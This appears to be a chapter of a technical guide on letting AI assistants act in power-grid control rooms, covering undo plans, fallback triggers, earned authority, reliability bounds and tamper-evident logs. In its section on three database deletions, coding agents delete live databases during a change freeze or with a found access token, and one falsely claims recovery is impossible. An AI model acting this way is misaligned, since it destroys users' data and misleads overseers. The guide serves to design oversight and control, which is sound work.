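| Time needed | 10 minutes, at 4 MW a minute |
| Conditions for safe use | Parallel line back in service, G7 still at 270 MW, and a new study showing L2 below 200 MW throughout |
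| Deadline | Start by 14:50 and finish by 15:00, when new generation schedules begin |
| Who may trigger it | Operator at desk 3 or the shift supervisor. The assistant may only request it |

The prior state is recorded for comparison, and nobody should restore it without checking the current state. If a command lowered G7 from 310 MW to 270 MW and another operator has since lowered it to 260 MW for an unrelated reason, restoring 310 MW would cancel both changes. Requiring G7 to still be at 270 MW would stop the reversal and make someone find out what had changed.

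Deadlines for undoing an action are easy to miss when the action involves several systems. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that software services attach the time limit and other conditions for undoing an action to each reply. If an action depends on several services, the earliest of their limits applies to the whole action. A control room also has to subtract the time the reversal takes, so the latest safe time to start it here is 14:50.

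*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a design in which a model can call a rollback tool to request a reversal, but the call itself can't change anything in the environment. The model must give a reason for each request. In a control room, the request would go to the operator, and the log would keep the reason as the model's own text.

Some actions will have no compensating action, and the plan should list "none" for these. Software may also fail to save the prior state. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, an action that was restorable only because of the saved copy is then no longer classed as restorable, and in their file tests the software did not make the edit.

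### When to leave the equipment as it is

Automatic reversal is fast, but it can repeat the original problem. Suppose a rule restores generator G7's output whenever L2 falls below 200 MW. At 199 MW, the rule would start raising G7's output, and L2 would be over its limit a minute later. If a second rule lowers G7's output whenever L2 is above 200 MW, the two rules could keep raising and lowering it until someone stopped them.

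Reversing an action automatically when communication fails can do more damage than leaving it in place. If every generator returned to its earlier setting on losing contact with the assistant, a single network fault could move dozens of plants at once, possibly during the storm that prompted the new settings. Holding the present settings would leave the network in a state that operators had already studied.

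Holding is usually safer than reversing when equipment is within its limits, conditions are stable and nobody has checked what the reversal would do. The operator should still supervise L2, which has a margin of only 1 MW at 199 MW, and decide in advance what to do if the flow rises. CISA and ASD's ACSC call for failsafe mechanisms that return AI-enabled processes to conventional automation or manual control. The utility can use such a mechanism to withdraw the assistant's authority without moving G7.

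Waiting is the wrong choice when the harm grows by the minute. The plant with the wrong chlorine dose treats another 30,000 litres each minute, so its conventional controls should correct the dose as soon as they detect the error. They should return to a dose that staff have verified for the current flow and water quality, because stopping the chlorine could send undisinfected water to customers.

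### Three database deletions

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent deleted it during a freeze on changes, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then stated that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that rollback was impossible.

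The agent was wrong that a rollback couldn't restore the data, and SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already listed database changes as reversible by rollback. According to SaaStr, the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. A control room therefore needs its own tested list of what it can restore and how.

According to documentation quoted by The Stack, the rollback also included the conversation with the AI. In a control room, that would remove part of the evidence, so the utility has to store session records where a rollback cannot change them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem and said in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company had started separating development databases from live ones. Replit now warns that restoring a backup replaces the current data, which users can then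 recover only with help from its support staff.

A case from February 2026 is better documented because the engineer responsible, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how he used the Claude Code agent with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of those it manages. Grigorev had changed computers without copying the list, so Terraform started creating duplicates of existing resources. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. He then copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the current list with an older one that described his live course website.

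The agent then ran Terraform's command to delete everything on the list. This removed the website's servers, its database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups. The agent was trying to reverse a mistake, but it used the wrong record of what to reverse. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev told readers that the incident was his fault. He now keeps separate backups and restores one into a new database every night to check that it works.

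In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single request deleted the database and its backups, leading to a 30-hour outage. In the hosting company Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the customer's machine and sent the deletion through Railway's programming interface, where it took effect at once. A person who deleted the same data through the website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

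Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Its staff had told another customer, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* about a deletion on 13 April, that such deletions were permanent. For a utility, the difference between the two routes matters more than the deletion. An operator's console may require confirmation or a delay when a direct connection to the same equipment doesn't, so engineers need to classify each route an assistant could use.

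A utility can apply several of these lessons directly, such as keeping backups where the same command can't delete them and practising recovery before an emergency. But all three companies got their data back because a copy still existed, and a utility can't restore a burnt-out transformer that way. PocketOS also couldn't undo its customers' 30 hours without service, and for a power network the lost hours are often the main harm. The three cases became public because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often agents cause damage or how often recovery succeeds.

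### Research on undo for AI agents

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, the information it has gathered, from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some changes to the world. Restoring one without the other leaves the assistant with wrong information. If G7 returned to 310 MW while the prompt still gave its output as 270 MW, the assistant would base its advice on 270 MW. If only the prompt were restored, the assistant might propose the same 40 MW reduction again.

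*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from earlier attempts for the agent to use on the next one. This suits a sandbox, where software can restore every file and process. In a control room, it could help with a series of simulations, but no program can return the real network to a checkpoint.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems that adapt the saga pattern. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions while it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them if a measure of severity gets worse. Preparing compensating actions early gives engineers a chance to check them, which they should do because a model may have written them. The fixed reverse order is less suitable for switching, since a line may have tripped after the first step. Before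 an action runs, POLAR's own method scores how reversible it is. The version tested didn't simulate the complete state after the action, so a utility would still need a power-flow study.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that someone else had later changed. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later work in all eight cases. Restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit protected the later work every time, but left the agent's edit in place. The third method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It worked in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything in the four where they were on the same line. The tests were small and didn't include simultaneous edits, but stopping when changes conflict is also a good rule for equipment.

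An agent also has to know whether its action took effect before it can decide whether to reverse it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a request take effect and then dropping the confirmation. It used two small open models on office and cloud-computing tasks, in 2,880 pairs of runs with and without this fault. The models completed the task in 83.5% of the runs without the fault. In the pairs where they did so, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the software simply sent the request again, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second payment. Further tests with commercial models found a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

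Giving each request a unique number prevented duplicates on the three tasks where the receiving service checked for repeats, but not on services that ignored the number. A log kept only on the agent's side raised recovery to only 43.9%, from 42.8% with simple resending, because it couldn't show whether the other system had acted.

The wording of a command also affects what happens when software repeats it. If the software sends "lower G7 by 40 MW" twice, output may fall by 80 MW, while "set G7 to 270 MW" gives the same result both times. But if an operator has since moved G7 to 260 MW, a late repeat of the second command would undo that change. The gateway should therefore give each command an expiry time and check G7's current setting before repeating a command.

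## Granting and withdrawing authority to act

In the execution-mode example, a shift supervisor had given the assistant permission to lower generator G7 by up to 50 MW without asking. Before that, someone at the utility had to decide whether a language model should have such a permission at all and what evidence would justify it, and specialists disagree about both questions.

### Whether a model should ever act alone

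In February 2026 the blogger Tom Alrich argued, in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the transmission grid. Alrich accepts that every technology carries some risk, but thinks a risk should be taken only if the user can assess it beforehand and the supplier can fix serious faults. People can judge whether an older expert system is safe by reading its if-then rules, but they can't read a language model that way, so a utility can't be sure that the model will never disconnect a line in response to an emergency that doesn't exist. If that happened, the supplier could block that particular behaviour but couldn't rule out a slightly different version of it.

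Alrich concludes that models fall short because the grid needs 100% certainty. That standard would also exclude human operators and most conventional software. A better reply is that a utility can audit the enforcement layer even if it can't audit the model. But the layer stops only the errors that someone has written a rule against. If the limit is 50 MW, it can block a 60 MW reduction but would allow a 40 MW reduction at the wrong power plant.

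Alrich does not object to a model advising an authorised person, unless that person follows the advice blindly. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that allowing such advice is less safe than it looks.

Others would let a model act within narrow limits that ordinary software checks. The best evidence for this view comes from the tests by Mylonas and colleagues on the simulated Greek grid. Under adversarial pressure, the model requested an unlisted tool 15 times, and the software layer blocked every request. However, the tools in that system moved no equipment. Limits also protect a network only if every action within them is tolerable. A 5 MW change is harmless on most days but may not be when a line is close to its emergency rating, so the limits have to depend on the state of the network.

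Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose expanding an agent's authority one skill at a time, as its record improves. Their main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. For most promotions, the rate must be below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three batches earlier. The outputs must also score well enough on a validated quality measure, if one exists, and a person must authorise the promotion. If the correction rate later rises too far, software demotes the agent without needing a person's approval.

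A utility would have to adjust this rule. Taken literally, it would never allow promotion of an assistant that needed no corrections in either batch, because a correction rate of zero can't fall. A more serious weakness, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that approval fatigue can also lower the correction rate, so they recommend planting errors periodically. Their trial used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, with another model as judge. It measured the quality of answers, so it provides no evidence that promoting an agent this way is safe.

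*Soei* (2026) applies the same idea to programming agents. It grants a level of autonomy for one class of task at a time and lowers it automatically if, for example, a model upgrade makes the results worse. Keeping records is optional at the lowest level, where the agent only suggests code. A control room should keep records even while the model only advises, because it needs them to decide whether to give the model more authority.

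A utility can combine earned authority with fixed limits. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a ceiling on an agent's authority, declared by whoever is responsible for the agent. The agent's authority rises and falls below that ceiling with the current evidence. A utility could set the ceiling at zero for protective relays and at 50 MW for changes to G7's output, and even a perfect record would not raise either limit. The remaining disagreement is over how much a good record proves.

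### From offline tests to bounded execution

The usual path has four stages: offline tests, silent operation, advice, and closed-loop control. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, guidance from a training company, recommends connecting a model to live systems only after it has proved reliable, and then only in read-only or advisory mode. Before the model starts giving advice, a utility can add silent operation (also called shadow mode), in which the model receives live data but nobody on shift sees its proposals. A vendor-sponsored interview on Energy Central describes moving step by step from operator support to closed-loop control, in which software acts on measurements without waiting for a person.

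| Stage | What the assistant may do | Log data that support the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Work on saved and simulated cases, with no connection to live systems | Results on past incidents, refused tool calls, and answers to prompts with a planted error, such as an old line limit |
| Silent operation | Receive live data and make proposals that operators don't see | Each proposal and its time, what the operator did, and a power-flow study of both |
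| Advice | Show proposals to the operator | Edits, rejections and reasons, review times, and forecasts compared with measured results |
| Bounded execution | Take listed actions within fixed limits | Limits checked, network state before and after, and every fallback |

GridOptions, a tool for transmission control rooms, is at the advice stage. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), it offers several plans for preventing overloads over the next 24 hours and leaves operators in full control. The paper described AI decision support in these control rooms as still in its infancy.

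During silent operation, the operator decides without seeing the assistant's proposal, which provides evidence that the advice stage can't. The timestamps have to show that the assistant made its proposal first. If the assistant's prompt included measurements taken after the operator lowered G7, it could have inferred the decision from them.

Even independent agreement is not the same as being right. Suppose that during silent operation the assistant makes the same choice as the operator in 180 of 200 cases, and that each case has exactly one correct choice. Later studies show that the operators were right in 190. The assistant's accuracy could then be anywhere from 85% to 95%:

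- If operators were right in all 20 disagreements, the assistant was right in only 170 cases. In the other 10 cases where operators were wrong, it made the same mistake.
- If the disagreements include all 10 of the operators' mistakes, and the assistant was right each time, it was right in 180 + 10 = 190 cases.

Engineers have to check a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. The operator and the assistant may both have relied on the outdated 215 MW limit for L2, and the 90% agreement rate would be the same whether or not they did.

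### What a clean record proves

Suppose an assistant has acted n times without a failure, and each action was an independent trial with the same reliability p, the probability of success. The chance of a completely clean record is p multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true reliability were below this bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The 590 runs in the main test of the Greek system give a bound of 99.49%, and the 1,416 runs across four models give 99.79%. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen bound:

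| Lower bound on reliability | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 15 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 4.1 years |

A bound of 99.49% would allow about 37 failures a year at 20 actions a day. It also applies only to the safety rules the researchers checked, not to whether the assistant chose well.

The bound for a rule depends on how many trials tested it. In the main test, only 75 of the 590 runs involved a task that needed approval. All 75 followed the approval procedure, which gives a bound of 96.08% for the approval rule.

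Repeated trials weaken the calculation further, as Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge. Their 590 runs came from 118 tasks, each run five times, and those tasks had only 87 distinct wordings. The bound would be 97.5% if each task counted once and 96.6% if each wording counted once. The right figure depends on how well one run predicts another, which nobody knows exactly.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much dependence between tests can matter. Their model adds the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case this probability is 1, so the first test determines the result of all the others, and the later tests add no information. Software that fails once in 1,000 demands would then have a 99.9% chance of a clean record, whether engineers ran ten tests or a million.

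Salako and Zhao apply the method to a reliability target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, set for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. If the tests are independent, an assessor needs about 46,050 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the system meets the target. They then suppose that the assessor has a slight suspicion (5%) that results come in clusters, and make the most pessimistic assumption consistent with it. Confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean record can start to look like a sign that the tests were too easy or that the scoring missed failures. This is a worst-case calculation. A utility can guard against both problems by including hard cases and planting known errors to check the scoring.

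*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. Suppose the assistant's 100th action fails. A 99.99% bound would then require 29,956 further clean trials if the count restarted, or about 47,300 if the failure stayed in the record.

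Rare emergencies limit what even four clean years can prove. If one action in 500 follows a line trip, the 29,956 trials include about 60 such cases, and the bound for them alone is:

0.05^(1/60) = 95.1%

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) reports that a grid-control program, which was not a language model, kept a simulated network running for about 95% of its normal survival time under random disturbances. When the disturbances came from a program trained to cause trouble, three measures of the grid-control program's performance fell below 30% of normal. The second test was harsher than most emergencies, since real storms aren't aimed at a program's weaknesses, but it shows that a good record under ordinary disturbances may not carry over to other kinds.

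Few utilities will run one model version for four years, and each new version makes the old record less relevant. Live records can therefore support modest reliability claims, such as 99.9%, for actions whose failure does little harm. A few wrong 5 MW adjustments a year may be acceptable if the operator can easily correct them. Opening the only line to a town needs much stronger evidence than these records can provide.

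### When many companies use AI

A record for one assistant also can't show how a network behaves once many companies have assistants. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, explored this in simulations. Its players, called "operators", represent companies that generate power or supply it to consumers, not people on shift. At each step, the program randomly picks one player to change how much power it produces or takes. Players usually choose what is best for them, but occasionally choose badly. A score for the whole grid combines their benefits and costs and falls when supply and demand don't match.

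Players with AI could choose any level of power, while the others could move only a little from their current level. For each number of AI users, the researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps. When one or three generators and the same number of suppliers used AI, the grid's score rose steadily. When six or more of each used AI, more runs fell into a much worse state. In the researchers' version of the original model, no run that settled in that state recovered.

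Large mistakes caused the slide. AI users could choose freely and occasionally made a mistake too large for the next players to offset, while players without AI made mistakes small enough for others to correct. Three other advantages of AI (acting more often, losing contact less often and choosing the best option more reliably) didn't cause the slide. When the researchers restricted AI users to small changes as well, the slide disappeared, but the final score was lower than with a few unrestricted users.

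According to RAND's account for general readers, companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. But the model only limited how far each player could move, and didn't simulate whether players understood each other's moves. It also had no line failures or cascading outages, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they based it on. The simulations are weak evidence about real grids, but they do give a reason to cap the size of each change an assistant can make, even if the assistant usually chooses well.

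### Triggers for fallback

Fallback withdraws a model's authority to act and returns the task to advisory mode, conventional automation or manual operation. The enforcement layer should apply the triggers for fallback, because a model with bad data may be unable to detect that anything is wrong. An operator should also be able to stop the assistant at any time with one control and without giving a reason.

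The thresholds below are illustrations for the task of relieving overloaded lines. A utility would have to set its own.

| Trigger | Test | Where control goes | Who may restore authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A reading that the action depends on is over 20 seconds old | Operator, using other meters | Shift supervisor, after 30 minutes of good data |
| Missing log | The log server hasn't confirmed the last entry | Operator, without the assistant | Shift supervisor, after staff have tested the log |
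| Failed check | The measured flow falls outside the forecast range, or the layer refuses three calls in an hour | Advisory mode | Responsible engineer, after finding the cause |
| Calibration drift | Fewer than 165 of the last 200 "90%" ranges contained the measured value | Advisory mode, with the ranges marked unreliable | Responsible engineer, after testing new ranges on recent cases |
| Changed model version | The version that answered isn't the approved one | Operator, while the new version runs silently | Operations manager, after offline tests and a new silent period |
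| Unusual network state | The lines out of service form a combination that the tests didn't cover | Advisory mode, with a new study for each proposal | Shift supervisor, once the network is back in a tested state |

Returning an assistant to advisory mode isn't always safe, because if its data is stale, its advice will be as poor as its actions. The Greek system handles one version of this problem by displaying a fixed message about the missing data, instead of an answer, when fewer than half of the expected measurements are available. That threshold may suit a study of past demand, but a single missing reading can be enough reason to stop a command to a power plant.

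The trigger for an unusual network state applies even when nothing about the assistant has changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. A severe disruption makes the test results irrelevant, even though the model, tools and credentials haven't changed. The software can then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade or restrict the agent to recommendations. Shajari tested the method only with a simulated broker, and a utility would have to define an "unusual" network much more carefully than this example does. Too broad a definition will trigger fallback so often that operators get little benefit from the assistant, while too narrow a definition will let the assistant keep acting in untested conditions.

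### Half-finished sequences and handover

Fallback can interrupt a sequence of commands. Suppose the assistant is lowering G7 by 40 MW in four equal steps and loses its authority after two. G7 is at 290 MW, and the flow on L2 is:

212 MW − (0.35 × 20 MW) = 205 MW

The line is still 5 MW over its normal limit. The gateway should cancel the two commands that it hasn't sent, and treat the result of any unconfirmed command as unknown until measurements show whether it took effect. It can't recall a command that the plant has already accepted. The operator then decides whether to finish the reduction, hold G7 at 290 MW or raise it again.

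Queued commands need particular care because they may already have passed every check. In Shajari's design, the software labels each approval with the number of the current authority state. If it approved a trade under state 41 and the agent's limit has since fallen, the current state is 42 and the software rejects the trade. This check has to happen at the last point before the command takes effect, which in a control room is normally the gateway to SCADA.

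Stopping some switching sequences immediately would leave the network in a worse state than finishing them. Engineers should mark safe stopping points in advance and let conventional software continue the sequence to the next stopping point, if the software can still check each step.

The fallback alert needs to appear on the main alarm display, with a sound, because a message in the assistant's chat window is easy to miss. A useful message for L2 would be: "Assistant stopped 14:09. L2 reading is stale. G7 at 290 MW, two of four steps done. L2 last read 205 MW, limit 200. Emergency allowance ends 14:35." If nobody acknowledges it within a minute, the alarm should go to the shift supervisor. The log should record when the message appeared and when someone acknowledged it, because the task may have had nobody in control between those times.

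A sudden handover is itself a hazard. The triggers are most likely to fire during a disturbance, when the operator is busiest and may not have followed what the assistant was doing. In the 1999 experiment on levels of automation, people recovered less well from a failure when the automation had been carrying out decisions for them. Workload adds to the problem. Suppose an assistant is managing 12 overloaded lines, and an operator needs four minutes to understand and take over each one:

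12 × 4 = 48 minutes

One operator could take over seven lines if there were only 30 minutes before they overheated. The utility should therefore put no more tasks in execution mode than the staff on shift could take over in time. It can also warn operators early when a reading starts to arrive late, have them regularly do the task by hand, and use conventional automation to hold the equipment steady during the handover.

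### Restoring authority

Restoring authority should be harder than withdrawing it, because restoring it too early can lead to another wrong command, while an unnecessary withdrawal usually takes some of the operator's time. Faults may also be intermittent. If authority returned as soon as a lost reading came back, a failing communication link could make the same task switch back and forth between the model and the operator several times in ten minutes, and the operator would never be sure who had control.

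Weber and Taneja build in this asymmetry by requiring a demoted agent to meet the promotion criteria again and receive a new human authorisation before it regains the higher level. A control room could use a lighter version of this process after a brief loss of data, which is little evidence about the model itself, and the full version after a wrong command or a change of model.

Withdrawal still has to be selective, because frequent false alarms would cause many of the handovers the utility wants to avoid. A doubtful meter on L2 is a reason to stop actions that depend on L2, but the assistant could keep adjusting a generator on the other side of the network. A missing log should stop every action, because nobody could later establish what the assistant had done.

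The person who restores the model's authority should sign in under their own name and record the cause of the fallback, the evidence that it has been fixed, and the new limits, which may be lower than before. After a wrong command to G7, for example, the operations manager could let the model make changes of up to 10 MW for the first month and require approval for anything larger.

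## Making the log trustworthy and usable

A manager who restores a model's authority after a wrong command relies on the log to learn what went wrong. The log can serve as evidence only if it is complete, in the right order, protected from alteration and still readable years later. Ordinary software logs rarely have to meet that standard, because developers mostly use them to find recent bugs.

### Finding missing entries

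The simplest way to detect missing entries is to number them. The program that creates an entry numbers it before sending it to the log server, so if entry 4,463 follows entry 4,461, entry 4,462 is missing. In the record of the overloaded line, the missing entry might be the refused study. If the log server did the numbering, an entry lost on the way there would leave no gap in the numbers.

Numbering doesn't reveal entries missing from the end of a log, so each program should also send a numbered "still running" entry (a heartbeat) every ten seconds or so. A longer gap then means that something has failed, even during a quiet shift.

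If an entry was never created, engineers can find the omission only by comparing the log with another system's records. If the assistant has its own identity in the logs, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends, engineers can easily list the SCADA commands that Assistant 1 sent in a day and match them with the session records.

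| SCADA log | Session records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Command C-5581 | Command C-5581 | The records agree |
| Command from Assistant 1 | Nothing | The session record is incomplete, or another program used the assistant's account |
| Nothing | Command sent | The command never reached SCADA, or the SCADA log is incomplete |

Prompts and rejected proposals never reach SCADA. To check that the log includes them, engineers can compare its count of model calls with the model server's count or the provider's bill.

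A blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. Less than two hours earlier, a telephone call had revealed a missing log entry at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes how FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed shortly after 14:14. A major transmission line tripped and reconnected at 14:27. The neighbouring utility AEP had an indication of this and called at 14:32, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. For over an hour, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room realised that the computers were failing, and the operators used outdated information to discount what others told them.

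FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to signal that its alarm software had failed. Support staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarm software was still frozen. Chart printers kept scrolling while their pens repeated the last valid measurement. A utility should therefore test a log by sending a known entry through the whole system and reading it back from storage, rather than just checking that the logging program is running.

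### Putting events in order

The 2003 investigators also had trouble ordering the entries they did have. According to the U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), some timestamps were wrong because the recording computers had a backlog of data to process, and others because nobody had set the clocks to the national time standard. A better clock doesn't fix errors caused by a backlog if the computer stamps each event when it processes it rather than when it happens. The investigators had to find events with reliable times and use them to cross-check the rest. Four weeks after the blackout, they still didn't know the times of some events to the second.

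The grid failed so quickly that a timing error of two seconds could make an effect appear to come before its cause. Lines across Michigan disconnected at 16:10:37, a large power plant there and a line from Pennsylvania into Ohio at 16:10:38, and four lines between Pennsylvania and New York between 16:10:40 and 16:10:44. The investigators went through thousands of data items, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that wider use of synchronised recorders would have made this work significantly faster and easier. It recommended recording each event's time where it occurs, using a signal from GPS satellites.

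The same problem affected the investigation of the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the official investigation as finding that the exact order of many events was hard to determine, partly because some data were not accurately synchronised. Some plant owners also had no fault recordings, so the investigators couldn't establish why those generators had tripped. They could still explain the blackout as a whole. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, attributes it to several interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and a cascade of generator disconnections.

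Computers usually synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server. The computer notes when it sends a request (t1) and receives the reply (t4), and the server notes when it receives the request (t2) and replies (t3). The estimated difference between the clocks is:

offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) ÷ 2

Suppose the four readings are 100, 135, 136 and 111 milliseconds. The offset is (35 + 25) ÷ 2 = 30 milliseconds, so the computer's clock is 30 milliseconds behind. The formula assumes the messages took equally long in both directions. They spent 10 milliseconds travelling in total, so the estimate could be wrong by up to 5 milliseconds. The log should keep these offsets so that an investigator can correct timestamps from a clock that later turns out to have drifted.

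The clock accuracy a control room needs depends on the events it wants to compare. If one event is recorded by a clock accurate to within e1 and another by a clock accurate to within e2, their order is certain only when their timestamps differ by more than e1 + e2.

| Events to put in order | Time between them | Largest combined clock error |
|---|---|---|
| Trip of the parallel line and the snapshot used in the study | 58 seconds | Just under 58 seconds |
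| Operator's click and the command to G7 | 1 second | Just under 1 second |
| The same click and command, with faster software | 40 milliseconds | Just under 40 milliseconds |
| Two breakers opening in a cascade | 5 milliseconds | Just under 5 milliseconds |

Existing standards for clock accuracy in grid equipment vary widely. *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems* (Goldstein, 2018) lists 1 to 3 seconds for SCADA and state estimation, 2 milliseconds for disturbance recorders, and less than about 1.7 microseconds for devices that locate line faults. EPRI (2024) describes a NERC standard for solar, wind and battery plants that calls for 1 millisecond at the plant level but allows 100 milliseconds at individual units, because carrying a clock signal through the plant is hard.

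An assistant's log doesn't need timestamps accurate to the microsecond. If the clocks on the assistant's server and the operator's console are each accurate to within 10 milliseconds, investigators can tell whether a click came before or after a command when the two are more than 20 milliseconds apart. If the breaker's recorder is accurate to within 1 millisecond, they can also measure the time between the command and the breaker's movement to within 11 milliseconds.

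They should take the breaker's time from that recorder, not from the SCADA display. SCADA readings refresh every 4 to 10 seconds, so a trip at 14:05:02 might not reach the control room until 14:05:10. A model call at 14:05:06 would then come after the trip but before the assistant could have received any sign of it. Logs should also use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), because 01:30 occurs twice when local clocks go back in autumn.

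Some of the order of events is recoverable even when the clocks are wrong. A command can't arrive before the gateway sends it, so if SCADA's receipt timestamp is 300 milliseconds earlier than the gateway's send timestamp, the two clocks differ by at least that much. The parent steps in a session record also establish which output led to which call, regardless of the timestamps.

### Hash chains

Someone with access to the log could still change an entry without disturbing the numbers or times. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, computes a short code from any text, like the checksum of a model file. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two texts with the same code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

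h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h(0). The table shows three entries and what happens if someone later changes 270 MW to 250 MW in the first entry. The codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal: set G7 to 270 MW | h(1) = H(h(0), record 1) = 7c1e | e83b |
| 2 | Approved at desk 3 | h(2) = H(7c1e, record 2) = b240 | 5d07 |
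| 3 | Command C-5581: set G7 to 270 MW | h(3) = H(b240, record 3) = 19fa | c466 |

If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates them will find that entry 1 no longer matches its hash. But a forger who can edit the whole log can also replace all three hashes, which makes the false version consistent. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a consistent chain, ending at b240.

The utility therefore has to store the newest hash, 19fa, somewhere the forger can't reach, such as another department's system. It should send the latest hash there often, because entries added since the last copy aren't protected. With hourly copies, someone could rewrite up to an hour of the log without being caught.

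If the log matches the outside copy, the entries the copy covers and their order haven't changed since it was made. The match doesn't show that those entries were true when written or that every event was logged. For example, if faulty software records "approved" when the operator never clicked, the chain will preserve the false entry. Engineers still need to compare the log with SCADA and the other independent records.

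### Storage the assistant can't change

A hash chain reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it or recover the original text. Write-once storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones, or their deletion, until a set date. Staff therefore correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the earlier one. The utility still needs a second copy elsewhere, because a fire could destroy the storage and an administrator may be able to shorten the protected period.

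The assistant must not be able to edit its own log, directly or indirectly. The gateway, the enforcement layer and the software around the model should write the entries, and the assistant's account should have no permission to alter or delete them or to turn logging off. The log's credentials also shouldn't be on any machine the assistant can search, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it found on a customer's machine.

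An intact log can still become unreadable. After ten years, equipment may have new names, the program that displayed the sessions may no longer run, and someone may have lost the key to the encrypted files. The utility should store entries in a plain, documented format, along with the equipment names and field definitions in use at the time. Someone should open a few old sessions every year to check that they are still readable. The applicable laws and standards determine how long the utility must keep the log.

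### The cost of keeping and reading it

Storage is cheap. Suppose a control room has 200 sessions a day, and each takes up 0.5 MB:

200 × 0.5 MB × 365 = 36,500 MB, or about 36.5 GB a year

Reading the sessions takes much more work than storing them. Ten years of sessions would fit on an ordinary laptop, but at five minutes each, reading one day's sessions would take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, which is more than two people's full-time work.

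Reviewing ten random sessions a day would take 50 minutes, but if one session in 200 has a serious error, the sample would include such an error only about every 20 days. Reviewers should also read every session with a refusal, a fallback or a missing entry. Each prompt in a session repeats most of the previous one, so software can shorten the work by showing only what changed.

### Sensitive details about the network and the staff

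The log is also valuable to an attacker. The record for L2 shows which line overloads when another is lost, by how much, and how long the operator has to respond. CISA identifies network diagrams, equipment inventories and operating sequences as data of lasting value to attackers, and notes that measurements such as voltages and flow rates can reveal an organisation's activities. Prompts combine all of this information. If an outside company hosts the model, that company may hold its own copy of the prompts, outside the utility's access controls.

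Different people need different parts of the log:

| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Operator | Own sessions, and those handed over from the previous shift |
| Engineer who maintains the assistant | Prompts, outputs and tool calls, with staff names hidden |
| Investigator | The full record of one incident, for a limited time |
| Log administrator | Storage and backups, but not the text |
| Vendor | Redacted extracts |

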